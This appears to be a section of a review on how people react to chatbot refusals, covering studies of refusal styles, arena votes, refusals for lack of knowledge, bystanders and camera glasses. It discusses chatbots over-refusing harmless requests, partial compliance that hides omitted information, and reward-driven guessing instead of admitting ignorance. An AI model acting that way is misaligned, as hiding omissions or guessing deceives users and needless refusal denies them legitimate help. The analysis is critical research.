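Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added partial compliance. In their experiment, 480 people in the United States each sent two requests to each of four simulated chatbots, which produced ratings of 3,840 replies. Participants picked topics from a list, but the researchers had prepared the requests, and GPT-4o had written the replies in advance.

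Every request sounded harmless, and the researchers gave participants a harmless or harmful motive to imagine. One request was for ways to make fire without matches, either for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime. The table shows invented examples of how a chatbot might answer this request in each style.

| Style | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because someone could use it to start a dangerous fire." |
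| Redirection | "I can't go into ways of starting fires, but I can suggest how to keep warm at a campsite." |
| Partial compliance | "People have made fire without matches for thousands of years. Most methods use friction, sparks or sunlight, and they all take patience." |
| Full answer | "Hold a magnifying glass so that sunlight falls on dry grass in the smallest possible spot. When the grass smokes, blow on it gently." |

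Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7:

| Style | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Satisfaction was 3.45 points lower for a flat refusal than for a full answer, but only 1.41 points lower for partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues therefore write that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by more than half. Adding an explanation to a refusal recovered 0.77 of the 3.45 points, or less than a quarter. It raised transparency ratings more, by about a point and a half. People evidently noticed that the chatbot was being open, but they still hadn't got what they asked for.

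Partial compliance has a serious drawback in this experiment, because the chatbot hid that it was holding something back. The researchers defined it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't say that anything is missing. Participants still rated it as at least as transparent as a refusal with a reason. They could judge only how open the reply seemed, and a camper who got the vague reply about friction and sparks would probably just think the chatbot wasn't very good. Critics made the same objection to the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

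A chatbot can also say what it has left out, as in "I've left out the dose because it could kill the dog." The experiment didn't test partial compliance with this kind of disclosure, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain if users were told about the omission.

The choice of requests also put the explained refusals at a disadvantage. The requests included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse either. An explanation makes such a mistake easier to see, and the user is then right to be annoyed. The problem is realistic, since Li and colleagues cite evidence that models may refuse to help people get around a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. But an explanation may help more than it did here when the reason for refusing is sound.

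### Does the user's motive matter?

The estimates published by Zheng and colleagues show two opposite effects when satisfaction is calculated separately for users with harmless and harmful motives. These effects largely cancel out on average, so the two groups were about equally satisfied overall, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that motive hardly mattered.

| Style | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
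|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People with a harmful motive were somewhat more satisfied with refusals and somewhat less satisfied with full answers. Presumably they could see why a chatbot would refuse them. These differences roughly cancel out because everyone saw as many full answers as replies in the other four styles.

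The paper reports the opposite, that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. This seems to be a statistical error. The researchers' model has terms for the motive, the style of the reply, each combination of the two, and whether the reply suited the motive. The last term adds no information, because the motive and the style already determine whether they suit each other. As a result, many different sets of estimates fit the data equally well, and the individual estimates can't be interpreted. The averages in the table aren't affected, because they are the same for every set.

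Participants were role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role. Someone who really wants to read his ex-wife's deleted messages may be less accepting of a refusal than someone who is pretending.

Even people with a harmful motive were most satisfied with a full answer, which Zheng and colleagues call concerning. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot should have refused.

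### Votes on real requests

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a request to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each limited to one request. To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a smaller language model to classify the rest, with about 88% accuracy.

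"Ethical" refusals are made on legal, moral or safety grounds, and "technical" ones are due to missing information or abilities. Some answers raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task, for example by discouraging gambling and then giving the betting formula the user wanted.

| Answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
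| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13%. The difference remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing and how long their answers were, with ethical refusals reducing the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and technical refusals by 21.

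One explanation is that people accept being told what the model can't do more easily than they accept being judged. But people also get the two kinds of refusal for different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price may get no useful answer from either model, while someone who is refused an edgy joke by one model may get it from the other. Pasch also counted "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" as an ethical refusal when the request was about hacking, so the category includes refusals that contain no moral judgement.

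Answers with ethical caveats did surprisingly well, partly because some were compared with refusals. They won only 27% of the time against ordinary answers, but after the same adjustments, a caveat reduced the chance of winning by only about 7 percentage points. This suggests that people mind being told about a concern much less than they mind getting no help. It is also the best available hint that users might accept a partial answer that says what it leaves out, but only a hint, because many of these answers may have left nothing out.

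Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the request was clearly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects unsafe text, flagged 30% of the requests that chatbots refused on ethical grounds. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of the others won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept refusals more readily when the reason is obvious.

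That may be so, but the other model was probably also more likely to refuse a sensitive request, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against a helpful answer. For requests about illegal activity, 51% of the contests were ties, which fits this explanation.

The evidence on detailed refusals has a similar weakness. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer were about 9 points more likely to win, a large increase against an average of 8%. The extra length may have come from reasons, alternatives or just more words. But across all answers, the same increase in length raised the chance of winning by about 8 points. The visitors seem to have liked long answers in general, so these figures are weak evidence that they wanted refusals explained. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the request also did slightly better, by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and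 2.5 for technical ones.

A big advantage of votes over experiments like Zheng's is that the visitors wrote the requests themselves and presumably cared about the answers. But a vote doesn't record why somebody preferred an answer, and we can't tell from it whether the refusal was right. A visitor who wants help with a scam will vote for the model that provides it. These visitors also chose to spend time on a website for comparing models, where a refusal gives them little to compare, and some may have been testing the models' limits. The votes are therefore good evidence that visitors prefer answers to refusals, but they don't reliably measure how much refusals bother ordinary users. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and they often refused harmless requests, such as those for jokes or help cheating in video games.

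### When the chatbot doesn't know

A chatbot may also decline to answer because it would otherwise have to guess. Nahar and colleagues studied this kind of refusal with 599 people in the United States in February 2026. Each participant read 18 questions, such as whether spicy food causes ulcers or whether to wash chicken before cooking it. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers of two short sentences in advance and falsify half of them.

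Participants in five groups each saw 18 chatbot replies and rated their satisfaction with each one from 1 to 5. One group saw only answers, two groups saw 2 refusals, and two saw 4. In one of the two groups at each refusal level, the chatbot said only that it was unable to answer. In the other, it also gave a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

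| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none |
| 2 refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In all four groups with refusals, people were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer. They rated the accuracy of the false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the true ones. Since 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, they considered the false answers doubtful, on average, rather than wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, but not that they would choose an answer they know to be false.

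At the end, the same people agreed fairly strongly (4.12 out of 5) that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. People can easily approve of caution in general and still be annoyed when they don't get an answer.

Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when the chatbot refused twice, but by a non-significant 0.18 points when it refused four times. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

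Repetition is another possible reason. The chatbot had only two explanations, so people who saw four refusals read each explanation twice, while those who saw two read each once. A stock phrase that sounds thoughtful at first may sound like an excuse when repeated. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more refusals by giving people four refusals, each with a different, specific explanation.

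The explanations were also untrue, because the researchers assigned them to questions regardless of the models' results. Real chatbots can also give inaccurate reasons, and this experiment shows that such reasons can increase satisfaction.

People disliked the individual refusals, but their ratings of the chatbot's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the five groups. The difference between the group without refusals and the average of the others was 0.09 on a 5-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28).

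Refusals didn't make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, even though a source that sometimes admits ignorance should be more believable when it does answer. In every group, half of the answers the chatbot gave were false, so refusing hadn't made it more reliable, and participants who noticed some of the errors had no reason to think it had. A fairer test would use a chatbot that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, and let people see over time that its remaining answers are more accurate.

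### Who minds most?

People differ in how much they want definite answers, a trait psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about 1.9 points whatever a person's score, although the researchers had expected people with a high need for closure to dislike refusals more.

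In their overall judgement of the chatbots, people with a high need for closure rated the one that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. People with a low need rated it slightly lower, but that difference wasn't significant. After the session, people with an average or high need for closure viewed AI refusals less negatively if they had been given explanations. This association wasn't clear among people with a low need.

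People with a high need for closure were also worse at recognising false answers. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. The difference is modest, but it means the users who most want a chatbot to answer every question are slightly more likely to believe it when it is wrong. Making refusals rarer to please these users would expose them to more errors, so it would be safer to keep the refusals and explain them better.

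### Which findings apply to both kinds of refusal?

The refusals in Zheng's study and the ethical refusals in Pasch's data concern safety, while those in Nahar's experiment concern a lack of information. People dislike unexplained refusals of both kinds, and an explanation helps with both, at least when people don't see it often.

The benefit may not always disappear when refusals are frequent. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, three of the eight replies each person saw openly refused the request, a larger share than the four out of 18 in Nahar's frequent group. Explained refusals still scored 0.77 points higher than flat ones on a 7-point scale. But each person saw only one explained refusal, so the explanation couldn't become repetitive. The two results fit the idea that explanations lose their effect when repeated, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

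The finding that people prefer a false answer to a refusal doesn't apply to safety refusals. When a chatbot declines because it lacks knowledge, the alternative is often a wrong answer that harms the person who asked, and that person may come to appreciate the refusal if they learn the chatbot would have been wrong. When it declines for safety, the alternative may be a correct answer that helps the user harm somebody else, and a user who wanted to cause harm has no such reason to change their mind.

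Partial compliance also works differently when a chatbot is unsure of the answer. If it doesn't know the year a bridge opened, it can honestly give just the decade. If it instead wrote a vague paragraph about bridges to hide the gap in its knowledge, the user might be more satisfied than with a refusal but would not find out about the gap. Nahar and colleagues did not test either reply.

### What happens when satisfaction trains the model

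To train a chatbot on people's preferences, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer an answer that may be wrong to "I don't know", the chatbot learns to guess.

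Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The chatbot could say "State College", which is wrong, or say that it isn't confident enough to answer. The user may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still rate that response higher because it is at least an answer.

Their satisfaction ratings show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose two chatbots each get 100 questions and know the answers to 90. The first guesses the other ten and gets them all wrong, while the second declines them and explains why. If people react as they did in the experiment, the average satisfaction is:

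- guessing: 0.9 × 3.78 + 0.1 × 2.97 = 3.70
- declining: 0.9 × 3.77 + 0.1 × 1.91 = 3.58

The chatbot that gives ten false answers scores higher. A chatbot trained only on these ratings should never refuse, however little it knows, because even an answer that is certain to be false scores 2.99 points, while a refusal scores 1.91.

A developer could correct this by deducting points for false answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. But to make a chatbot decline whenever it is less than 75% sure, the developer would have to deduct about 6.7 points for each false answer, more than the whole 5-point scale. Someone would also have to identify the false answers.

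This calculation unrealistically assumes that the developer uses only satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues tested six programs that score answers: five widely used reward models from a public leaderboard, and GPT-4o acting as a judge. The programs often ranked partial compliance, the way of refusing that users liked best, last. When the user's motive was harmful, several ranked the flat refusal first, although users liked it least.

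The reward models' rankings also differed. On a second set of requests, which looked harmful but could be harmless in context, two of the models ranked the full answer first regardless of the user's motive.

The chatbots' behaviour broadly matched these scores. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than the other ways of refusing. All nine are now old, but the pattern seems to have lasted, since the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 partly complied with only 4% of harmful requests.

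Zheng and colleagues see this as a gap between training and what users want, and would like to close it. That would help when a chatbot refuses a harmless question about vaccines. But the partial compliance they tested leaves out information without saying so, and users didn't rate it lower for this. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would be teaching it to hide its refusals. Scoring deliberately vague answers low may therefore be a useful safeguard, even if nobody intended it.

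The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users showed the danger of training on users' approval. But ignoring dissatisfaction would also be a mistake, because a chatbot can avoid false answers by declining far too many questions, and users would then be right to complain. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers among the models compared, but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered.

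Part of the problem is the timing of the ratings. In Nahar's experiment, people rated each answer before they knew whether it was true. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell sharply once people learned that an answer was wrong. If developers collected ratings after users learned the truth, false answers would probably score much lower, perhaps lower than refusals, though these experiments didn't test that comparison. Later ratings would help only when a chatbot refuses because it doesn't know the answer. When it refuses to help a user read another person's messages, it protects the privacy of someone who doesn't rate the reply.

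## When do users and bystanders trust the same AI system differently?

If a man asks a chatbot to help him read his ex-wife's messages and it refuses, he sees the refusal but she doesn't. She is a bystander, and bystanders differ from users in what they need from a system and in how much of it they can see.

| Bystander | Example | What they need | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlooker, who sees the exchange | A student reading a classmate's chat | Enough information to judge whether the reply is right and reasonable | The reply with its hedges, labels and notices, but often not the earlier messages or the settings |
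| Person nearby, whom a device may record | A woman exercising near a man who wears camera glasses | To know whether he is recording her and how she can object | At most a small light |
| Affected person, who lives with what the user does with the answer | The ex-wife | Protection from harm, and correct advice if somebody acts on her behalf | Usually nothing |

The same person can be in more than one of these positions. The woman in the gym is near the glasses while they record, and she becomes an affected person if the man posts the video.

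Trust, as usually defined, depends on whether a person expects the system to help them reach their goals. If a chatbot refuses to help a man read messages that his ex-wife wants to keep private, both could understand the refusal perfectly and still trust the chatbot to different degrees, without either being mistaken, because they want different things. Users and bystanders may also disagree because only the user has seen the indicators. A better display could give both the same information, but their trust could still differ because their goals do.

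### One hundred people ask for an address

These goals can conflict sharply. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to find out where somebody lives. Ninety-five have harmless reasons, such as returning a lost wallet or sending a wedding invitation. The other five are each looking for a person who moved away to escape them, and the chatbot can't tell their requests from the rest.

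The chatbot could refuse everyone, or explain to everyone how to trace a person through public records and social media. It could also partly comply by suggesting that users ask a mutual friend to pass on a letter, and saying openly that it has left out ways to trace a private address. Suppose this partial answer is enough for 60 of the 95 harmless users, but one of the five others uses it to trick a friend into giving away the address.

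| | Harmless users who get what they need | People whose pursuer finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 of 95 | 0 of 5 |
| Complies partly | 60 of 95 | 1 of 5 |
| Answers fully | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 |

The harmless users do best with full answers and worst with refusals, and users in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues rated such replies in the same order. The five people in hiding do best with refusals and worst with full answers.

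To choose between the policies, the developer has to decide how many helped users, h, would make up for one person found by a pursuer. Full answers are then worth 95 − 5h, partial answers 60 − h, and refusals 0. Full answers are best if h is below 8.75, partial answers if h is between 8.75 and 60, and refusals if h is above 60. If the five pursuers only want to send unwelcome birthday cards, h may well be below 8.75, but it is surely above 60 if they want to kill.

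This calculation assumes that nobody could find the address without the chatbot. If users could find it just as easily with a search engine, a full answer adds less danger, but harmless users also lose less when the chatbot refuses.

Users' ratings can't settle the question, because the people in hiding don't rate the replies and would be outnumbered 100 to 5 if they did. They also have no occasion to start trusting a chatbot that protects them, because a woman in hiding will probably never hear that it refused to help her pursuer. She may well hear about a chatbot that helped somebody else's pursuer, so her trust is likely to depend more on the news than on how the system usually behaves.

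### Watching a chatbot and using one

A short search found no experiment that compares how much users and bystanders trust the same chatbot, though one may exist. The available evidence is indirect because most of it concerns robots, human advisers or camera glasses, and some measures liking or preference instead of trust.

The closest match to this question is *Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026). Some participants talked to a chatbot, while others only viewed a vignette, a prepared example of a chat. A human name and a typing indicator made the chatbot seem more human to those who viewed the vignette, but had no detectable effect on those who talked to it.

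Seeming human isn't the same as being trusted, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with much of the research on indicators. Warren and colleagues, for example, tested confidence labels by showing people a screenshot of somebody else's chat. These participants were onlookers, and actual users may have responded differently.

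### What onlookers think of a refusal

Researchers have studied onlookers' reactions to refusals mainly with robots. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people in the United States videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left to take a call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

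The robot objected with either a pointed question, such as whether the student was sure he should be asking, or a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw both objections to both requests and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

People found the rebuke far too harsh a response to the request for a hint. For the more serious request, about the wallet, they found the rebuke about right and the question a little too mild, although the evidence on both points is weak. Only the rebuke about the hint clearly made them like the robot less. A mild objection to the serious request did not have this effect, so Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of mildness.

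They also conclude that the force of a refusal should match how wrong the request is. The harshness ratings fit this well, but the likeability ratings suggest that people may simply dislike robots that tell others off. There was fairly good evidence that the wording of the refusal affected how much people liked the robot, but almost none that the request did (a Bayes factor of 1.13, where 1 means that the data favour neither view).

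The study didn't measure trust, and it left out the wallet's owner, who had the most at stake and might have welcomed the rebuke.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) later examined which reasons a robot should give for refusing a request. In the study, 97 people watched videos in which somebody told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The act was always wrong and might well fail, so the robot had two true reasons to refuse. Each participant saw three of the nine possible requests and chose the best of four refusals for each.

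| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 (45%) |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 (43%) |
| No reason | 20 (7%) |
| Inability only | 13 (4%) |

89% of the choices included a moral reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a noticeable difference. One participant explained that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid on people. Participants who wanted both reasons often thought people should know what the robot can do, or that mentioning its limits would discourage the person from asking again.

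The experiment's design may have made inability seem a worse reason for refusing than it is. Participants had already read about the robot's abilities, so this reason gave them little new information, and the robot phrased it awkwardly, as a percentage chance of failing "to accurately push" the cup. Participants also rated even the mildest request as fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests that people disagree about.

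Users seem to have the opposite preference, since ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in the Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analysed. Perhaps a moral reason offends the person who asked, while an onlooker has nothing to lose by agreeing with it. But pouring hot coffee on a sleeping woman is also much more clearly wrong than most of what Arena users asked for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same refusals both to the people who made the requests and to onlookers.

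Hanson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips of robots in moral dilemmas, where both acting and not acting may break a rule. In that study, robots that justified their choice with a moral principle kept people's trust better than robots that correctly explained what had caused that choice.

People may also accept a machine more readily when it applies an existing rule than when it makes its own moral decision. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, report five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans in the role of upholding existing rules. Participants tended to assume that an AI has no ulterior motive. An onlooker might therefore trust "The law forbids this" more than "I consider this wrong".

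This advantage could easily disappear when people suspect the company behind the system. When Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with building AI models, some critics saw a commercial motive, and it wouldn't have helped to point out that the model itself had nothing to gain.

### A robot that asked passers-by for help

Onlookers can also react surprisingly well to a machine that signals uncertainty. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put what looked like a delivery robot, secretly controlled by two researchers, on a university campus in Sydney. The robot stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, and a pair of lenses flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture with the puzzling object highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. Most of those who helped told the robot that it could go on, and it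 did.

Yu and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot. Ten said they trusted it more because of what had happened, six saw no real effect on their trust, and one trusted it less. Some thought a robot that knows when to ask must be intelligent. Others liked having a say in what it did, and several were relieved that robots weren't about to take over the world.

The researchers point out that the passers-by weren't waiting for a delivery, so the robot's confusion barely affected them. A customer waiting for dinner might have found it less charming. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, where people needed an answer, those who saw "I'm not sure" in a search engine's answers were less willing to use it again. Having something at stake is the obvious explanation for the contrast, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

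There are other reasons to be cautious about the ten. The study had no comparison group that met a confident robot, and people judged the change in their own trust after a pleasant encounter that ended in success. Five participants also thought the robot's questions were part of its training, which may have raised their trust, but researchers were steering the robot and it wasn't learning from the answers.

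Most importantly, these were only the people who stopped. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed during the 15.5 hours of the study, and somebody helped on only 29 occasions, or roughly once for every 450 passers-by.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on. Nine hadn't realised that it needed help. The robot had a flag that waved for attention, which two people mistook for a greeting. Later it also had a beep, which three people took as a warning not to bump into it. Another nine understood that the robot was in trouble but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to somebody else or they felt unqualified.

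Users learn over time what a product's signals mean, but passers-by have only a few seconds and no instructions. One robot's explanation of its problem was clear enough, but people had to approach a stranger's machine and bend down to read it.

### Advice from somebody who uses AI

Many people never use the AI system that affects them, because a doctor, lawyer or adviser uses it on their behalf. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 157 people who played students planning their courses. A human adviser guided them through a series of screens, and they could not check the advice.

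For about half the participants, the adviser overlooked that one of the chosen courses wasn't allowed. In the version without AI, the adviser later found the mistake in a rule book. In the other versions, an AI assistant found it, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it monitored the session automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

The table shows how likely participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

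| Role of the AI | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Checked when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| Checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The mistake clearly damaged the adviser's standing, and trust in the adviser also fell, for example from 84.6 to 63.9 out of 100 in the version without AI. The drop in the table looks smaller when an AI was watching, but the differences between the three versions weren't significant. With 22 to 29 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest protective effect.

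Trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between people who saw it correct a mistake and people who saw it find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the AI got no credit for its work. They may be right, but the non-significant result is their only evidence for this. The paper's Bayesian analysis, which could have provided stronger evidence of no effect, tested whether it mattered how the AI became involved, not whether correcting a mistake raised trust in it.

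The AI was also never wrong, and it gave no reasons and no indication of its confidence, so participants had little information to use when they rated it. A client who saw "The rule book excludes this course" beside the correction might give the AI more credit, and could also check that reason.

This arrangement was unusually open because participants with an AI-assisted adviser could see the AI's part in the process. Outside an experiment, a patient may not know that her doctor consulted a chatbot. Unless the doctor tells her, she also won't know that the chatbot's answer was hedged.

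Professionals have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less than people who don't. This was true of professors, analysts, supervisors and others, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Observers seemed to regard the work as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology and consider AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

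Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI. That sounds like an argument for honesty, but it depends on the risk of exposure. Silence costs less trust on average if

chance of exposure < (trust lost by disclosing) / (trust lost by exposure)

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, for instance, a calculating professional would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. Patients and clients would then go without information they need, and honest professionals would lose trust for disclosing it.

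In the advising study, openly using AI seems to have reduced trust in the adviser only slightly. When there was no mistake, general trust was 83.3 with an AI available to the adviser and 84.6 without AI. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate drop in trust, but the two situations may also really differ. The advising assistant checked a person's work, while a professional who discloses AI use may seem to have let a machine do the job. If so, "I had an AI check this" should reduce trust less than "An AI wrote this", which would be easy to test.

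### What the recording light shows

Camera glasses look much like ordinary glasses, but can record video and often include an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. They are spreading quickly. Shipments of smart glasses without displays more than doubled in 2025, according to figures in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Bystanders usually get only one indicator, a small light that is on during recording.

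In *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), 232 current or potential wearers and 293 other people in China answered questions about these devices. Only 41.3% of the bystanders considered the light sufficient, and even fewer of the wearers did (35.3%). They chose from several possible reasons why it might fail:

| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
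| Somebody can cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |

The wearer of a camera knows whether he is recording, so he hardly needs the recording light. If the light looks off to the person opposite, the camera may be idle, the sun may be too bright for her to see the light, or tape may be covering it. Even when she sees the light, it doesn't show why he is recording, whether software is analysing her face, how long he will keep the video or who else will get it.

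The survey probably overstates how well the light works in the street, because all participants saw annotated photographs of the light and an explanation of what it means before they answered. Most people who walk past someone wearing camera glasses haven't had the light explained to them.

Wearers of the glasses and bystanders disagreed more about how recording and sharing should be handled than about the light. Across six imagined situations, concern about privacy averaged 5.07 out of 7 for bystanders and 4.59 for wearers. Bystanders also wanted more say before recording started, and more control over how recordings were shared, than wearers were willing to give. The gaps were largest among strangers in a gym. Wearers with more experience were less worried, but bystanders who knew the glasses well were as worried as those who didn't.

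Wang and colleagues recruited the wearers from enthusiasts' groups and the bystanders through university mailing lists. People who worry about cameras are less likely to join an enthusiasts' group, so the wearers may have cared less about others' privacy before they ever wore the glasses. Assigning the two roles at random would show more clearly whether wearing the glasses makes people care less.

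The groups also wanted different remedies. Both liked the idea of a sound, but 59.7% of wearers favoured telling people in person, compared with 34.5% of bystanders. An automatic message to bystanders' phones appealed to 41.3% of bystanders and 24.6% of wearers. Such a message wouldn't rely on the wearer being considerate enough to speak up, but it would require the glasses to communicate with nearby phones, which creates another privacy problem.

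People nearby also have to rely on the assistant to refuse requests that would harm them. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety for Whom?* with 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a short video from the wearer's point of view. The table shows how often four of the ten models gave an unsafe response, depending on who would be harmed.

| Model | The wearer | Somebody in view | A particular person elsewhere |
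|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (spoken answers) | 50.1% | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62.9% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 85.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Several models, but not all, protected the wearer less than people nearby. Han and colleagues regard this as a weakness. The difference may be partly defensible, because an adult can choose to take a risk herself but can't accept one on a stranger's behalf. Even the best of these four models at protecting people in view helped with 42% of the requests that would harm them, which is harder to defend. All the requests were harmful by design, so the test doesn't show how often the models refuse harmless ones.

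Someone wearing an AI assistant with a camera can hear its answers, but the person being filmed can't tell whether it has just refused to help the wearer or is explaining what to do next.

### When the user may hurt somebody

A chatbot can work against a bystander's interests without breaking any safety rule. Flattery, for example, makes users less willing to repair a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an exploratory comparison in which flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be one reason for this effect. Users still tended to prefer the flattery. If a woman asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding, a flattering answer may make her trust the chatbot more, but it may also be the answer her sister has most reason to resent.

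OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides when to report ChatGPT conversations to the police. Automated systems look for signs of planned violence, and trained staff review the flagged conversations. The most worrying cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies its criteria flexibly, so it may notify the police even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a time.

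Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT how much he hates his former business partner and how he imagines hurting him. The partner can't see the conversation, so he doesn't know to protect himself. He would want OpenAI to act early, even on uncertain evidence, because he could be killed if it waits too long. He might also want a warning, but OpenAI mentions only the police in its description and doesn't promise to warn him.

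The man's claim to confidentiality is just as serious. Many people have violent thoughts that they will never act on, and he may have turned to a chatbot because he could talk about his without frightening anyone. It is a real loss to him if strangers read those messages, even if they do nothing about them. If they misjudge him, the police may come to his door because of something he wrote in anger. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, but while an appeal can restore a closed account, it can't undo a visit from the police.

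The two men's interests partly overlap. If users expect OpenAI to report them for angry talk, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT, including a few who are dangerous. The partner would then lose the warning the rule was meant to give him, and the user would lose a conversation that might have calmed him down. A high threshold such as "imminent and credible" is therefore partly in the partner's interest too. But a threshold that is too high protects only the user, and the wording alone doesn't show how high OpenAI sets it. Both men could judge the rule better if they knew how many reports the company makes and how many are mistaken.

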